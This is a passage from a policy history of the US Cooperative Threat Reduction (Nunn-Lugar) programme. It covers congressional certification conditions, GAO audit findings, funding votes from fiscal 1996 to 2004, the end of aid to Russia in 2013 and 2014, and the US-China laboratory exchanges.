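| Defence authorization, January 2006 | General | Permanent waiver authority |
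| Public Law 110-53, August 2007 | General | Repeal |

Members who resisted a permanent waiver for chemical weapons doubted that Russia had declared its whole stockpile. Conservatives also suspected that Russia was still developing germ and chemical weapons in laboratories closed to foreigners. Some members went further and considered Russia's military modernisation and its nuclear cooperation with Iran more important than threat reduction. For them, the advantage of a short waiver was that the administration had to ask Congress again.

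John Spratt replied that there was "nothing to be lost in destroying these stocks," whether or not Russia had declared everything. This is a good answer if the danger is theft. Lugar had seen shells at Shchuch'ye so small that three would fit in a briefcase, and once destroyed they cannot be stolen, even if Russia has others hidden elsewhere. The answer is weaker if the aim is to deprive Russia of chemical weapons, since Russia would still have any stockpile it had hidden.

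### From permanent waiver to repeal

In *Eliminating the Obstacles to Nunn-Lugar* (2004), Lugar argued that the conditions had halted new projects for more than six months. He shared the conditions' goals but thought that eliminating the weapons should come first. He gave the length of the delay but no dollar figure. The Congressional Research Service says that the failure to certify helped leave significant sums unspent. That money could still pay for later contracts, so the lasting harm was delay. Lugar expected Shchuch'ye to destroy 1,700 metric tons of nerve agent a year, so if the funding gap made the plant open six months late, it would stay 850 tons behind schedule.

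The three-year authority ran out on 30 September 2005. Congress could extend it, make it permanent or remove the conditions. Rice, now secretary of state, wrote to Lugar in June endorsing removal, but said the administration would consider alternatives such as a permanent waiver. On 21 July the Senate voted 78 to 19 for Lugar's amendment to remove the conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *President Gains Permanent CTR Waiver Power*. The roll call in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 200* shows that all 19 opponents were Republicans, but that 34 Republicans voted in favour.

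The House had not agreed to remove the conditions, and the negotiators dropped that provision. They gave the president permanent authority to waive the conditions each year but still required him to explain why. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate had asked only for the permanent waiver. The Arms Control Association's more detailed account says the Senate sought removal, and Rice's letter supports this because she endorsed that option. The act became law on 6 January 2006, more than three months after the old authority had expired.

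In the next defence bill, the Senate tried again to remove the conditions, and the House refused again. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2006 elections, and the resistance in the House ended.

Congress repealed the conditions in Public Law 110-53, an act to carry out recommendations of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which became law on 3 August 2007. Editorial notes in the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) show that the act removed the original conditions, and the U.S. Code (2007) shows that it also removed the ban on assistance in the 1993 act. The Congressional Research Service attributes the repeal to the defence authorization act, but that act became law only in January 2008, after the conditions had gone. The repeal of December 2014 removed a list that had not restricted the aid for seven years.

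### Did the refusal change anything in Russia?

Russia showed no public sign that the pressure was working. Alexander Yakovenko, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said that Russia was abiding by both conventions and that Washington had offered no "concrete facts." He accused the Americans of trying to distract from their own conduct, including their opposition to a compliance protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. A press officer at the Russian defence ministry asked Digges whether Russia wasn't better off if it was not destroying weapons. He may have been joking, but the threat could do little to hurt a military that was in no hurry to disarm.

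The administration had also weakened its threat by asking Congress for a waiver in March, before telling Moscow in April about its refusal to certify Russia. Russian officials could read the request and expect the money to return whether or not they opened their laboratories.

Four military biological facilities were still refusing to cooperate in 2004, according to Lugar. Russia did better on the six conditions for Shchuch'ye. Lugar counted four as resolved by January 2004, and Russia had promised a practical destruction plan by March. The conditions may have helped because they concerned a plant that Russia wanted and could not easily afford. But Russia still had not satisfied Washington that it had disclosed its whole stockpile, and doubts about that disclosure were among Bush's reasons for refusing to certify Russia.

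Congress also learned little about Russia from certification, since two administrations had reached opposite answers from the same facts. The explanations that Congress required from 2002 were more useful. A president who wanted a waiver had to explain why he could not certify Russia and why the spending was still in America's interest, so he could no longer cover up a known problem by reading "committed to" generously.

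The best argument for keeping the conditions is that a president could report honestly on Russia and then waive them. The Bush administration argued that this let the United States hold Russia to a high standard without stopping the work, while leaving open the possibility that a president might one day decline to sign a waiver. The arrangement caused much less delay after January 2006 than it had in 2002, because Bush no longer had to wait for Congress.

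But a president could suspend the aid without a certification law, and Congress could have required the same yearly explanation without freezing any money. Defenders of the law could answer that officials write such reports more promptly when funds depend on them, and they may be right. In 2002, however, security improvements at ten Russian weapons sites had to wait while the president and Congress argued over the terms of a waiver, even though both mostly wanted to fund the work.

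## What did the money achieve, and what did auditors find?

The Defense Department supplied most of the figures for CTR's results. On 15 May 1996, before the House voted on Solomon's ten conditions, Dellums read a letter from Perry into the Congressional Record. Perry wrote that CTR had provided "critical support" for removing more than 3,800 nuclear warheads from deployment and eliminating more than 800 launchers. He also wrote that Kazakhstan was free of nuclear weapons, Ukraine and Belarus would be within the year, and the United States had secretly taken 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan.

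Later in the debate, Hamilton went further and said that the programme itself had destroyed the 800 launchers and removed the 3,800 warheads. The evidence better fits Perry's wording, which allowed for Russia and its neighbours to have done much of the work themselves.

### What CTR caused and what it accompanied

The table sets the department's figures beside what GAO found out about the American contribution.

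| Result | Date and who counted | American contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads removed from deployment | 2,825 by mid-1995, over 3,800 by May 1996 (Defense Department) | Department gave no separate figure |
| Launchers and bombers eliminated | About 630 by mid-1995, over 800 by May 1996 (Defense Department) | No equipment for the first 400 or more in Russia |
| Warheads returned from Ukraine | About 700 by April 1995 (Ukraine) | Cranes, vehicles, fuel, protective blankets |
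| Warheads removed from Kazakhstan | All by April 1995 (GAO) | Some blankets and railcar equipment; under $50,000 in dismantlement aid |
| Enriched uranium removed from Kazakhstan | 600 kg in 1994 (GAO) | Part of the cost came from CTR funds |

At least 400 of the 800 launchers on Perry's list were gone before the American equipment arrived, so the equipment can have helped with at most about half of them. The department's figures are not enough to calculate a similar upper limit for warheads.

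The case that American aid directly helped is strongest in Ukraine. GAO reported in 1994 that the Pentagon had sent cranes, all-terrain vehicles, power saws, truck batteries and fuel at Ukraine's emergency request, and that Ukraine had used them to help return warheads to Russia. By January 1995 Ukraine had taken the warheads off all 46 of its SS-24 missiles and removed 40 SS-19s from their silos. American officials planned to pay more than 70 per cent of the estimated cost of dismantling the Ukrainian systems.

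In Kazakhstan and Belarus, by contrast, the weapons left before most of the aid arrived. By May 1995 Russia had withdrawn more than 45 missiles from Belarus, which had not yet received any dismantlement aid. CTR had spent $154 million in Kazakhstan by May 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of it after the warheads had gone. This timing is consistent with the Clinton administration's claim that the promise of aid had helped persuade both countries to disarm, since much of the help with dismantling missile bases would normally come after a country had given up its weapons. But it is also consistent with Kazakhstan having wanted to be rid of the weapons anyway.

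The uranium is a simpler case. Project Sapphire moved it from a poorly guarded site in Kazakhstan, where it could have been stolen, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. GAO did not class the operation as a CTR project, but the Defense Department used some CTR money to pay its part of the cost. Supporters could fairly count the move as a result of American spending.

GAO's finding in June 1995 that the aid had made limited material impact also came early in the programme. CTR had paid out about $177 million by then, roughly 6 per cent of what it would spend by May 2003. The auditors expected the aid to let Ukraine meet its START I obligations. For fiscal 2004 the Bush administration asked for less money to eliminate long-range weapons, partly because much of the work was complete. Critics could use the 1995 finding against officials' claims at the time, but it is weak evidence about the spending that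 followed.

### The objection that no warhead had been destroyed

Solomon told the House that the Russians were using the money to dismantle missile carriers and had "not destroyed one single warhead." Other critics said, more carefully, that CTR had not led to the verified dismantling of any warhead. The Clinton administration replied that the programme "never set out to dismantle warheads directly," and Russia had refused American help with that work.

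That described the projects accurately, but Solomon's standard had a basis in the 1991 law, which named the destruction of nuclear weapons first among its purposes. Supporters had argued for the law in the Senate partly by citing the thousands of warheads that Moscow wanted to destroy. Russia's refusal did not cover all foreign help, since France, according to the Defense Department, was supplying machine tools worth $5 million for dismantling warheads.

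The objection matters more for theft than for a Russian attack. Cutting up a missile submarine reduces Russia's ability to attack the United States, even if the warheads survive in a bunker. But it doesn't stop anyone from stealing those warheads, which was the danger Nunn and Lugar had stressed in 1991. Launcher counts therefore measure progress on only part of the original worry.

The programme achieved less in preventing theft. Between July 1992 and June 1993 the United States delivered 4,000 armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, and Russia used them on 600 long-range warheads coming back from Ukraine. Tactical warheads had worried Lugar most, but Russia had finished withdrawing them from the other republics shortly before the first blankets arrived. The programme also sent 115 kits to make railcars safer. American analysts told GAO that Russia's system for transporting warheads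 would still fall short of Western safety standards.

Progress in securing plutonium and enriched uranium was slower still. By February 2000 the Energy Department had finished installing security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Most of those 113 buildings held small quantities, and the work covered only about 7 per cent of the 650 metric tons of material the department had identified. Both critics of the programme and supporters who wanted to expand it could cite this figure.

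### Slow spending in the early years

The George H. W. Bush administration spent less than $30 million in the programme's first year. Congress had provided $1.2 billion after three years, of which the Bush and Clinton administrations had committed $434 million and spent only about a tenth of the total. By the end of 1994 they had lost the authority to spend $329 million because they had not used it in time. Some members of Congress suspected that the money was going on air fares and hotel rooms for American delegations to Moscow.

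The accounts for June 1994 show that little money had reached the countries that were giving up weapons. CTR had paid out about $50 million in all, including $46 million for Russia and about $30,000 for Ukraine.

These payment figures made the programme look slower than it was, because the department paid contractors long after they had done the work. For its 1995 review, GAO had officials ask the contractors on 18 projects what they had completed. The work was worth $205.7 million, almost double what the department had paid for it. This delay in payment is probably why Ukraine's cranes and fuel were missing from the 1994 total.

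Officials blamed most of the delay on the recipients. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million, and the Russian parliament delayed the Moscow science centre for almost two years. GAO accepted these explanations, but the Americans had also caused some delays. They first tried to adapt surplus American railcars to Russian railways, and when that proved difficult, they spent two years developing the kits instead. A container for storing plutonium failed a test in December 1994, and an independent analysis found technical and managerial faults.

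The program also moved slowly because the Pentagon had to take the money from its other accounts, until Congress began to appropriate it directly for fiscal 1994. In 1994 the department opened a separate CTR office to speed up contracts, and over the eleven months to May 1995 total payments more than tripled. Congress took more control in return. It had let the first Bush administration decide how to divide the first $400 million, but by fiscal 1995 it was approving or rejecting the request for each type of project.

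### The missing audits

CTR agreements gave the United States the right to inspect how recipients used the aid. When GAO reviewed the programme between October 1993 and July 1994, it found that the Defense Department had not carried out any audits. The department agreed with this finding and replied that the secretary had approved an audit plan and that it expected to begin auditing in the summer of 1994.

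It missed that date because Russia, and later Ukraine, raised concerns about the procedures, and these took months to settle. The department finished its first inspection, of a satellite communications link in Belarus, in January 1995, and finished inspecting railcar kits in Russia that May. Dornan's complaint was therefore out of date when he told the House a year later that the Russians "will not even let our auditors come over."

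Congress had ordered the department to report by 5 January 1995 on whether it could account for the aid, and had told GAO to check its report. The department put that date on the report but did not issue it until 31 May. In September GAO found that the report left out some of the year's audit work, did not describe the condition of the equipment as the law required, and included outdated and inaccurate lists of deliveries. These findings showed that, more than three years after the programme began, the department could not give Congress a reliable account of what it had sent, though they did not show that Russia had misused any of it.

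Oversight improved after that, and by June 2001 GAO's auditors considered it adequate, although some procedural limits remained (*Cooperative Threat Reduction*, 2001).

### Weapons scientists on American grants

CTR publicity often described the researchers paid by the Moscow science centre as "former" weapons scientists. In 1995 GAO interviewed the recipients of seven grants at three institutes, and they said they had worked on nuclear weapons or nerve agents. GAO also found that scientists who received grants could keep their jobs at institutes that still did weapons work. Some spent as little as 10 per cent of their time on the centre's projects, and the centre did not monitor how they spent the rest.

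Critics concluded that American money was supporting Russian weapons programmes. The State Department answered that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' income so that they would not sell their skills abroad, and that the centre banned spending its funds on weapons work. The centre also paid scientists directly rather than through their institutes. These rules made grants harder to divert, but they could not stop a researcher from living partly on American money while designing Russian weapons in his other hours. Officials at the centre doubted that most of the scientists were doing this, since many institutes were not paying regular wages. They thought the scientists stayed at the institutes for the social benefits.

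According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO took its finding to mean that the centres had failed to redirect the scientists. GAO's own report was more favourable and said the Moscow centre had made a good beginning. The centre had approved 130 projects involving 8,200 scientists and engineers, and its officials said these included at least 1,000 of the 3,000 people with the most dangerous knowledge. The scientists seemed to be staying in Russia, but nobody could tell how much the grants had to do with it.

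If the aim was to keep bomb designers from working for Iran or Libya, a part-time grant could succeed even when the recipient still did some work for Moscow. Congress seems to have accepted this, as it kept funding the centres. By May 2001 it had provided $227 million for those in Russia and Ukraine, according to GAO.

The Energy Department's programme for weapons scientists, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, did worse. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that only about a third of its money reached Russian institutes. In separate testimony that year, GAO raised a more serious concern than waste: the programme may have given Russian scientists information with military uses that could harm American security.

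The Clinton administration wanted to expand this kind of work despite the criticism. For fiscal 2000 it asked for $30 million for the programme and another $30 million for the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had started in late 1998 to create jobs in Russia's ten closed nuclear cities. Congress approved only $25 million for the programme and $7.5 million for the initiative, citing concerns from the GAO report. A year later it approved the full request for both and added several million dollars.

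### The rocket-fuel plant

During the 1990s the United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Russia to dispose of liquid rocket fuel that had been slowing the dismantling of missiles. While contractors were building the plant, Russia used the fuel to launch space rockets, leaving the plant with nothing to process.

The Defense Department Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) examined the case. According to a National Academies summary of its main recommendations, the auditors said the department should get Russia to commit to supplying whatever a project was meant to destroy, with a right to check and some remedy if Russia did not deliver. They said the department could also ask Russia to spend the proceeds from selling the fuel on Cooperative Threat Reduction, and that deciding what to do with the empty plant would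 save more than $197,000 a month.

The department replied that Russian agencies had agreed to amend their agreements to legally require Russia to use American aid as intended. It had also drafted an arrangement to give Americans continuous access to project sites. It was more doubtful about remedies, which it thought might be unwise policy.

Hunter argued that the United States had wasted the money and should have known that Russia would not use the plant. He added a provision to the fiscal 2004 defence authorization bill requiring the United States to station managers at CTR projects to make sure the projects met their objectives.

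The case also supported the opponents' older argument about what Russia would do without aid. Russia had said it could not handle the fuel alone, then found a profitable use for it. But the fuel was gone, as the United States had wanted, so the failure cost money but left no weapon in place.

GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) put the cost of two failed projects in Russia, including the fuel plant, at almost $200 million. The other was probably a plant for solid rocket motors, which the DoD Inspector General reviewed in 2003. Together they cost about 7 per cent of what CTR had spent by May 2003. The loss was serious, but it is hardly evidence that the whole programme was a waste.

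An on-site manager might have limited the damage by learning of the space launches while the plant was still under construction. But the manager could not have made Russia hand over the fuel, and could easily have reported that construction was going well. The inspector general's proposal for a binding Russian commitment addressed the problem more directly. By 2005, GAO found that the department had adopted a more structured way of managing its projects, although problems remained.

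## How much funding did opponents stop?

Between fiscal 1996 and fiscal 2004, Congress approved more than 98 per cent of the money that presidents requested for CTR. The House voted for less than the request in each of the first six years. The Senate usually defended the request, and the conference committee usually sided with the Senate.

The table shows, in millions of dollars, the amount the Defense Department requested, the amount in the House's version of the defence authorization bill and the amount in the final act.

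| Fiscal year | Request | House | Final | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 371.0 | 200.0 | 300.0 | 80.9% |
| 1997 | 327.9 | 302.9 | 364.9 | 111.3% |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 284.7 | 382.2 | 100% |
| 1999 | 442.4 | 414.4 | 440.4 | 99.5% |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 444.1 | 475.5 | 100% |
| 2001 | 458.4 | 433.4 | 443.4 | 96.7% |
| 2002 | 403.0 | 403.0 | 403.0 | 100% |
| 2003 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 100% |
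| 2004 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 100% |
| Total | 3,727.9 | 3,350.0 | 3,676.9 | 98.6% |

The figures come from two Congressional Research Service reports, which disagree in two places. The 2003 report gives the final sum for fiscal 2001 as $443.4 million in its introduction but $433.4 million in its account of the conference. The table uses $443.4 million because the 2012 report gives that sum and states that the conference raised the House's figure. With the lower sum, Congress would have approved 98.4 per cent of the funding requested over the nine years. The 2012 report also gives the request for fiscal 1999 as $440.4 million, which would mean that Congress approved that year's request in full.

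The House versions of the bills would have cut $377.9 million, about a tenth of what presidents requested. The final acts cut only $88 million, less than the programme spent on the idle rocket-fuel plant. Congress also added $37 million in fiscal 1997, so the net cut was $51 million.

Congress cut most of the $88 million from the bill for fiscal 1996, the first under the new Republican majority. This was the opponents' greatest success, but total funding for the work did not fall. It was $403 million, including $103 million that Congress moved to the State and Energy departments' budgets that year, compared with $400 million for Defense alone the year before. The transfer does not account for the cut, because the administration had requested the Energy Department's share separately.

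From fiscal 1992 to fiscal 2012, Congress authorized slightly more than presidents requested. The Congressional Research Service's yearly figures add up to $8.72 billion in requests and $8.79 billion in authorizations. In fiscal 2008, when Democrats controlled both chambers, the House added $50 million and the Senate added $80 million to a request that George W. Bush had reduced. The conference committee adopted the Senate's figure.

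### What the totals leave out

The executive branch lost more money through delay than through opponents' cuts. By the end of 1994, $329 million had lapsed, nearly four times the $88 million that opponents later cut. The Pentagon would have had to take the lapsed money from its other accounts, so much of it probably stayed in the ordinary defence budget, as opponents wanted, without their having to win a vote.

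The president's request is also an imperfect baseline for measuring cuts, because he may ask for less if he expects Congress to reject a larger request. Requests fell from $400 million for fiscal 1995 to $371 million and then $327.9 million as the Republicans took control of Congress. They fell partly because some work moved to other departments, and Clinton's officials testified in 1996 that CTR needed no extra money. But officials are expected to defend the president's budget, so their testimony is weak evidence of what they would have requested from a more supportive Congress.

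For fiscal 2002, the new Bush administration asked for about $40 million less for the programme than Congress had provided the year before. Congress approved the whole request, so the table shows no cut by Congress for that year. The Congressional Research Service warns against reading the smaller request as hostility, since several projects, including the plutonium store at Mayak, already had all the money they needed.

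Opponents had more influence over what the money was spent on. For fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2003, Congress approved the full request but restricted spending on the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye. It took $83.6 million out of the plant's budget for fiscal 2003 and let the administration spend it on storing and eliminating nuclear weapons instead. That amount was nearly as large as all the cuts in the table combined.

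This was a gain for members who considered Russian chemical weapons a minor threat, but it did not help those who objected that American aid freed Russian money for new missiles. For fiscal 1999 the House wanted to take $53.4 million from chemical weapons destruction and add $31.4 million for eliminating long-range arms in Russia and Ukraine. Aid for eliminating launchers was more likely to replace Russian spending than aid for destroying chemical weapons was, so the change would probably have freed more Russian money per dollar of aid. The gain was also temporary, since by fiscal 2004 the plant took about 44 per cent of the CTR budget.

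The 2002 freeze on new contracts also reduced a later budget request. For fiscal 2004 the administration asked for less money to eliminate Russia's long-range weapons, partly because it still had fiscal 2003 money that it had been unable to spend until Congress waived the certification requirement. Congress then approved the smaller request in full.

### Why the House usually lost

The Congressional Research Service attributes the Senate's greater support partly to the House's traditional dislike of foreign aid and partly to the programme's sponsors. Nunn had chaired the Armed Services Committee and presented the programme as a question of defence, so senators who distrusted foreign aid could follow him. Lugar remained an active supporter for many years, and Pete Domenici joined them as a leading sponsor in 1996.

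The House committee could write a lower figure into the bill, but members who wanted to stop the programme fell just short of a majority on the floor. Solomon's amendment, with its ten conditions, would have passed in May 1996 if ten members had switched sides. The same day, the House voted 249 to 171 for an amendment on defence conversion in the former Soviet Union, apparently Gilman's, according to Vote Smart, a group that compiles voting records. At least 47 of the members who voted for it had not voted for Solomon's. The House had a comfortable majority for ending an unpopular use of the money but not for ending the aid, and its negotiators probably found it easier to give way on the total than on the banned uses.

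Some of the House's cuts were also hard to defend on the opponents' own terms, because the projects did not look much like subsidies for new missiles. For fiscal 1998 the House rejected money for security at nuclear weapons storage sites and for converting the cores of Russian reactors that produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The administration wanted $41 million for the conversion, which would have reduced the amount of plutonium available to Russia. Better storage would have made warheads harder to steal.

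Members objected to some of the security work on practical grounds, because Washington and Moscow had not signed the agreements that some projects needed and large sums already committed had produced few visible results. The Senate still approved the whole request, and the conference committee restored all $97.5 million that the House had removed.

Opponents did better when they had evidence against a particular project. The House lost in conference when it tried to cut funding for the Shchuch'ye plant for fiscal 1999. The next year it could cite GAO's report on the plant, and the conference accepted a ban on construction. The Congressional Research Service gives the GAO study much of the credit, though the House's persistence may also have helped.

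### The amendment after the Tokyo attack

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, injuring more than 5,500 passengers. In June 1996, six weeks after the House voted on Solomon's conditions, Nunn, Lugar and Domenici used the attack to argue for expanding the programme.

In the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996), Nunn said the cult had more than 50,000 members in Russia and had tried to recruit nuclear scientists. He said it had also tested sarin on sheep in Australia, and that American intelligence had not known the group existed. Lugar added that Chechen rebels had left a 30-pound package of radioactive material in a Moscow park the previous November. Solomon had cited the war in Chechnya as a reason to withhold aid, but Lugar thought it made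 guarding Russian nuclear material more urgent.

The Tokyo attack was weaker evidence for guarding Russian stockpiles than the sponsors suggested. The cult had made its own sarin, so guarding those stockpiles would not have stopped the attack. The cult's interest in Russian scientists was more relevant, since the United States was already paying such scientists to do civilian research.

John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, supported the amendment but thought the debate focused too narrowly on Russia. He said stories of loose Russian weapons "make for great speeches and play well in the media". GAO had repeatedly found that the United States could not fully track the nuclear material it had exported.

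The amendment expanded the work of securing weapons and materials in Russia and the other former Soviet states, and strengthened border controls there and in the United States. It also had the Defense and Energy departments train American police, firefighters and medical staff. Nunn described an exercise in which referees ruled that the first hundred or so emergency workers who rushed into a mock attack had died.

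This combination made the amendment difficult to oppose, because senators could not reject the foreign aid without also voting against training for their own fire departments. Strom Thurmond, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, praised the domestic training and supported the amendment. But he questioned whether money for "these foreign assistance programs" should come out of the defence budget, and whether it was wise to help Russia while it was building SS-25 missiles and transferring nuclear technology to Iran and China. John Warner, a Virginia Republican, also supported the domestic parts and had doubts about the overseas ones. Solomon had raised much the same objections in the House.

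The co-sponsors also included the conservative Republicans Orrin Hatch of Utah and Phil Gramm of Texas, according to the Congressional Record. Biden estimated that the amendment could cost $235 million in the coming year and said that it was "not a giveaway program". He put average spending on Nunn-Lugar over the previous five years at $300 million, or about a tenth of 1 per cent of the defence budget.

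The Senate adopted the amendment, and the House accepted it in conference. It added $37 million to CTR and $57 million to the Energy Department's work on nuclear materials, so the final figure for fiscal 1997 was higher than the request, although the House had voted for a cut.

### Baker-Cutler and the attacks of 11 September

In March 2000 Bill Richardson, Clinton's energy secretary, appointed a panel to review his department's non-proliferation programmes in Russia. Its chairmen were Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, and Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel to Democratic presidents. In *A Report Card on the Department of Energy's Nonproliferation Programs with Russia*, Baker and Cutler (2001) concluded that the possible theft of Russian weapons or materials was "the most urgent unmet national security threat to the United States".

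They recommended spending $30 billion over ten years, or $3 billion a year. That was about 14 times the $214 million that Clinton had requested for fiscal 2001 for the department's material security work and its two job programmes for weapons scientists. Bleek called the proposal a "massive expansion".

The panel was bipartisan, but many of its members already favoured the aid. The members listed in Washington File's *Panel to Review Energy Dept.'s Nonproliferation Programs in Russia* (2000), a US government news release, included Nunn; David Boren, who had sponsored the 1991 airlift; and Lee Hamilton, who had opposed Solomon's amendment in the House. They knew the subject well, and their earlier support does not make their findings wrong, but it gave a sceptical member of Congress some reason not to consider the panel neutral.

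Lugar presided over a hearing on 28 March 2001 at which supporters publicised the report (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Department of Energy Nonproliferation Programs with Russia*, 2001). At first, the report did not persuade the new administration to spend more. Under Clinton, the Energy Department had planned to request more than $200 million for material security in fiscal 2002, but Bush asked for only $138.8 million.

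After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress restored the programme to about $179 million and added $120 million in an emergency spending bill, together more than double Bush's request. It also raised funding for the job programmes to $57 million, from the roughly $30 million he had requested. The Congressional Research Service attributes the increase for material security to renewed fear that terrorists might obtain Russian nuclear material. The Baker-Cutler report may have made it easier to find uses for the money, but its recommendations had not prevented the cuts in the spring.

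The effect on CTR itself was smaller. Its budget stayed at the $403 million Bush had requested for fiscal 2002 and rose by about 3 per cent the next year. Congress also kept the certification rules despite the terrorism argument, and a few months later those rules stopped new CTR contracts in Russia.

From fiscal 2002 to fiscal 2004 the House no longer voted to cut CTR's total. Fear of terrorism is one likely reason. Another may be that the requests now came from a Republican president, and House Republicans were less inclined to cut his requests than Clinton's. The administration's change of attitude is just as hard to explain. Bush had promised during his campaign to support the aid, and his officials began reviewing it before the September 11 attacks. They finished the review afterwards, concluded that most of the programmes "work well", and announced increases for some of them.

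### How American funding in Russia ended

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, the United States proposed in mid-2012 to extend the umbrella agreement that Russia had signed in 1992, with mostly the same provisions. In October 2012, Russian officials said they were prepared to let it lapse, and it expired on 17 June 2013.

Since 1992, Russia had become able to afford much of the work and, according to some observers, more than willing to pay for it. Its officials also did not want American contractors at sensitive military sites, even if refusing them meant losing the money. These changes made the old argument that American aid freed Russian funds for other uses stronger than in the 1990s. Yet the debate in Congress over it had already calmed by 2003, well before Russia's finances had fully recovered.

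Three days before the agreement expired, the two governments signed a protocol under a separate agreement that European countries already used for nuclear clean-up in Russia. The protocol let the Energy Department keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, to secure nuclear materials. Russia's defence ministry would not take part, which ended American help with eliminating long-range weapons and with guarding and transporting warheads. Joint CTR projects to destroy chemical weapons also stopped, though the two sides went on discussing technical cooperation.

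After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, House members again tried to make the aid depend on Russian conduct. The House version of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2015 would have barred either department from spending on threat reduction in Russia until its secretary certified that Russian forces had left the occupied parts of Ukraine. Russia would also have had to comply fully with treaties on intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces. The final act left out these conditions and let material security work continue, but said that most of it should end by 2018.

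The House had more success in limiting funding. *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia* (Reif, 2015) reported that in December 2014 Congress withheld all $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security work in Russia. This included $66.9 million for protecting and accounting for nuclear materials and $25.4 million for a programme that secured or removed vulnerable materials at civilian sites. The Senate's energy subcommittee had wanted to increase the two programmes' overall budgets from the requested $638 million to about $825 million, but the final bill closely followed the House's version and provided $597 million.

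Withholding the $92.3 million did not by itself stop the work. Reif found that the department still had roughly $100 million from earlier budgets to spend in Russia during fiscal 2015. A Senate staff member told him this was enough to finish existing projects and start new ones, if the energy secretary approved and Moscow agreed to cooperate.

In late 2014 Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept American help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

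### How much was Washington's choice?

Russia made the decisive choice about the Defense Department's programme when it let the 1992 agreement lapse, nine months before it annexed Crimea. Congress was still willing to pay at the time. The United States contributed to the failure of the talks by offering terms close to those Russia had accepted when it was much poorer. But the United States then accepted a different legal framework for the civilian work, and the Russian defence ministry still refused to join. This suggests that the ministry objected to any American presence at its sites, not just to the wording of the old agreement.

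The Energy Department's work is a more mixed case, because Congress had decided to withhold new money at about the time Russia withdrew. If Russia had agreed to continue, the leftover funds would have covered fiscal 2015, but the programme would have needed new money soon afterwards. Supporters in the Senate might have obtained some of it, as they had in the 1990s, but in 2014 they were defending a programme that the administration itself had been trying to cut. In August, 26 senators had complained to the White House about several years of proposed cuts to non-proliferation work, and the staff member told Reif that the administration's "inadequate" request had made it harder to find more money.

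Congress passed a law, signed by President Barack Obama on 19 December 2014, that bars the government from spending Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) money for any fiscal year after 2015 in Russia unless a law specifically authorises the work there (*50 U.S.C. § 3734*). The president cannot waive the rule, which was still in force in a copy of the U.S. Code updated on 6 April 2026. Congress also included a ban on Energy Department contracts and assistance in Russia in the defence bill for fiscal 2016, but let the energy secretary waive it on national security grounds.

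According to the explanatory report on the 2014 law, securing and destroying nuclear weapons was "now a Russian responsibility", and the United States should no longer pay without Russian cooperation. Duncan Hunter had argued similarly in 1996 that each country should pay for its own cuts. Opponents failed to stop the programme while Russia wanted the aid. By the time Congress barred CTR spending in Russia, the Russian defence ministry had been refusing the help for 18 months.

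## Did security aid to other countries meet the same opposition?

Most of the objections to CTR were about Russia, so the votes on it do not show whether members disliked Russia or disliked paying any foreign country to guard its weapons. The United States also worked on nuclear security with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001, and from 2004 it spent CTR money outside the former Soviet Union. Critics' objections differed from case to case, and fungibility was rarely the main one.

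### Exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Energy Department to bring its nuclear weapons scientists together with their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes the work that followed, which Prindle managed at Sandia National Laboratories. Scientists from Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, the three American weapons laboratories, dealt mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

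Their main project was a demonstration, planned for July 1998 outside Beijing, of modern ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese were to supply a vault-like room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans were to supply sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. The Energy Department was already installing systems of this kind in Russia, but the Americans and Chinese were still discussing whether to install one at a working nuclear site.

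Prindle stressed that each side made its own contribution, with "no money being sent to China". If China kept the American equipment, it may have saved the price of a few sensors, but that saving could not plausibly have paid for new missiles.

The Chinese also worried that the other side would learn their secrets. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, to help monitors tell ordinary blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing information about the size of past explosions. It had reason to be careful. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a Chinese physicist arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. What they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons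 more precisely.

### The Cox Report

In 1999 a House select committee alleged that China was using the exchanges to steal classified information about nuclear weapons, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The committee's chairman was Christopher Cox, the California Republican who had complained three years earlier about flats for Russian officers.

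*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Livermore laboratory, attributed the programme's suspension to the allegations. So did Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies Chinese nuclear policy. In *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, Zhang dated the exchanges to between 1995 and 1998, so joint work may have stopped shortly before the report came out, but he too wrote that the programme ended in the report's aftermath.

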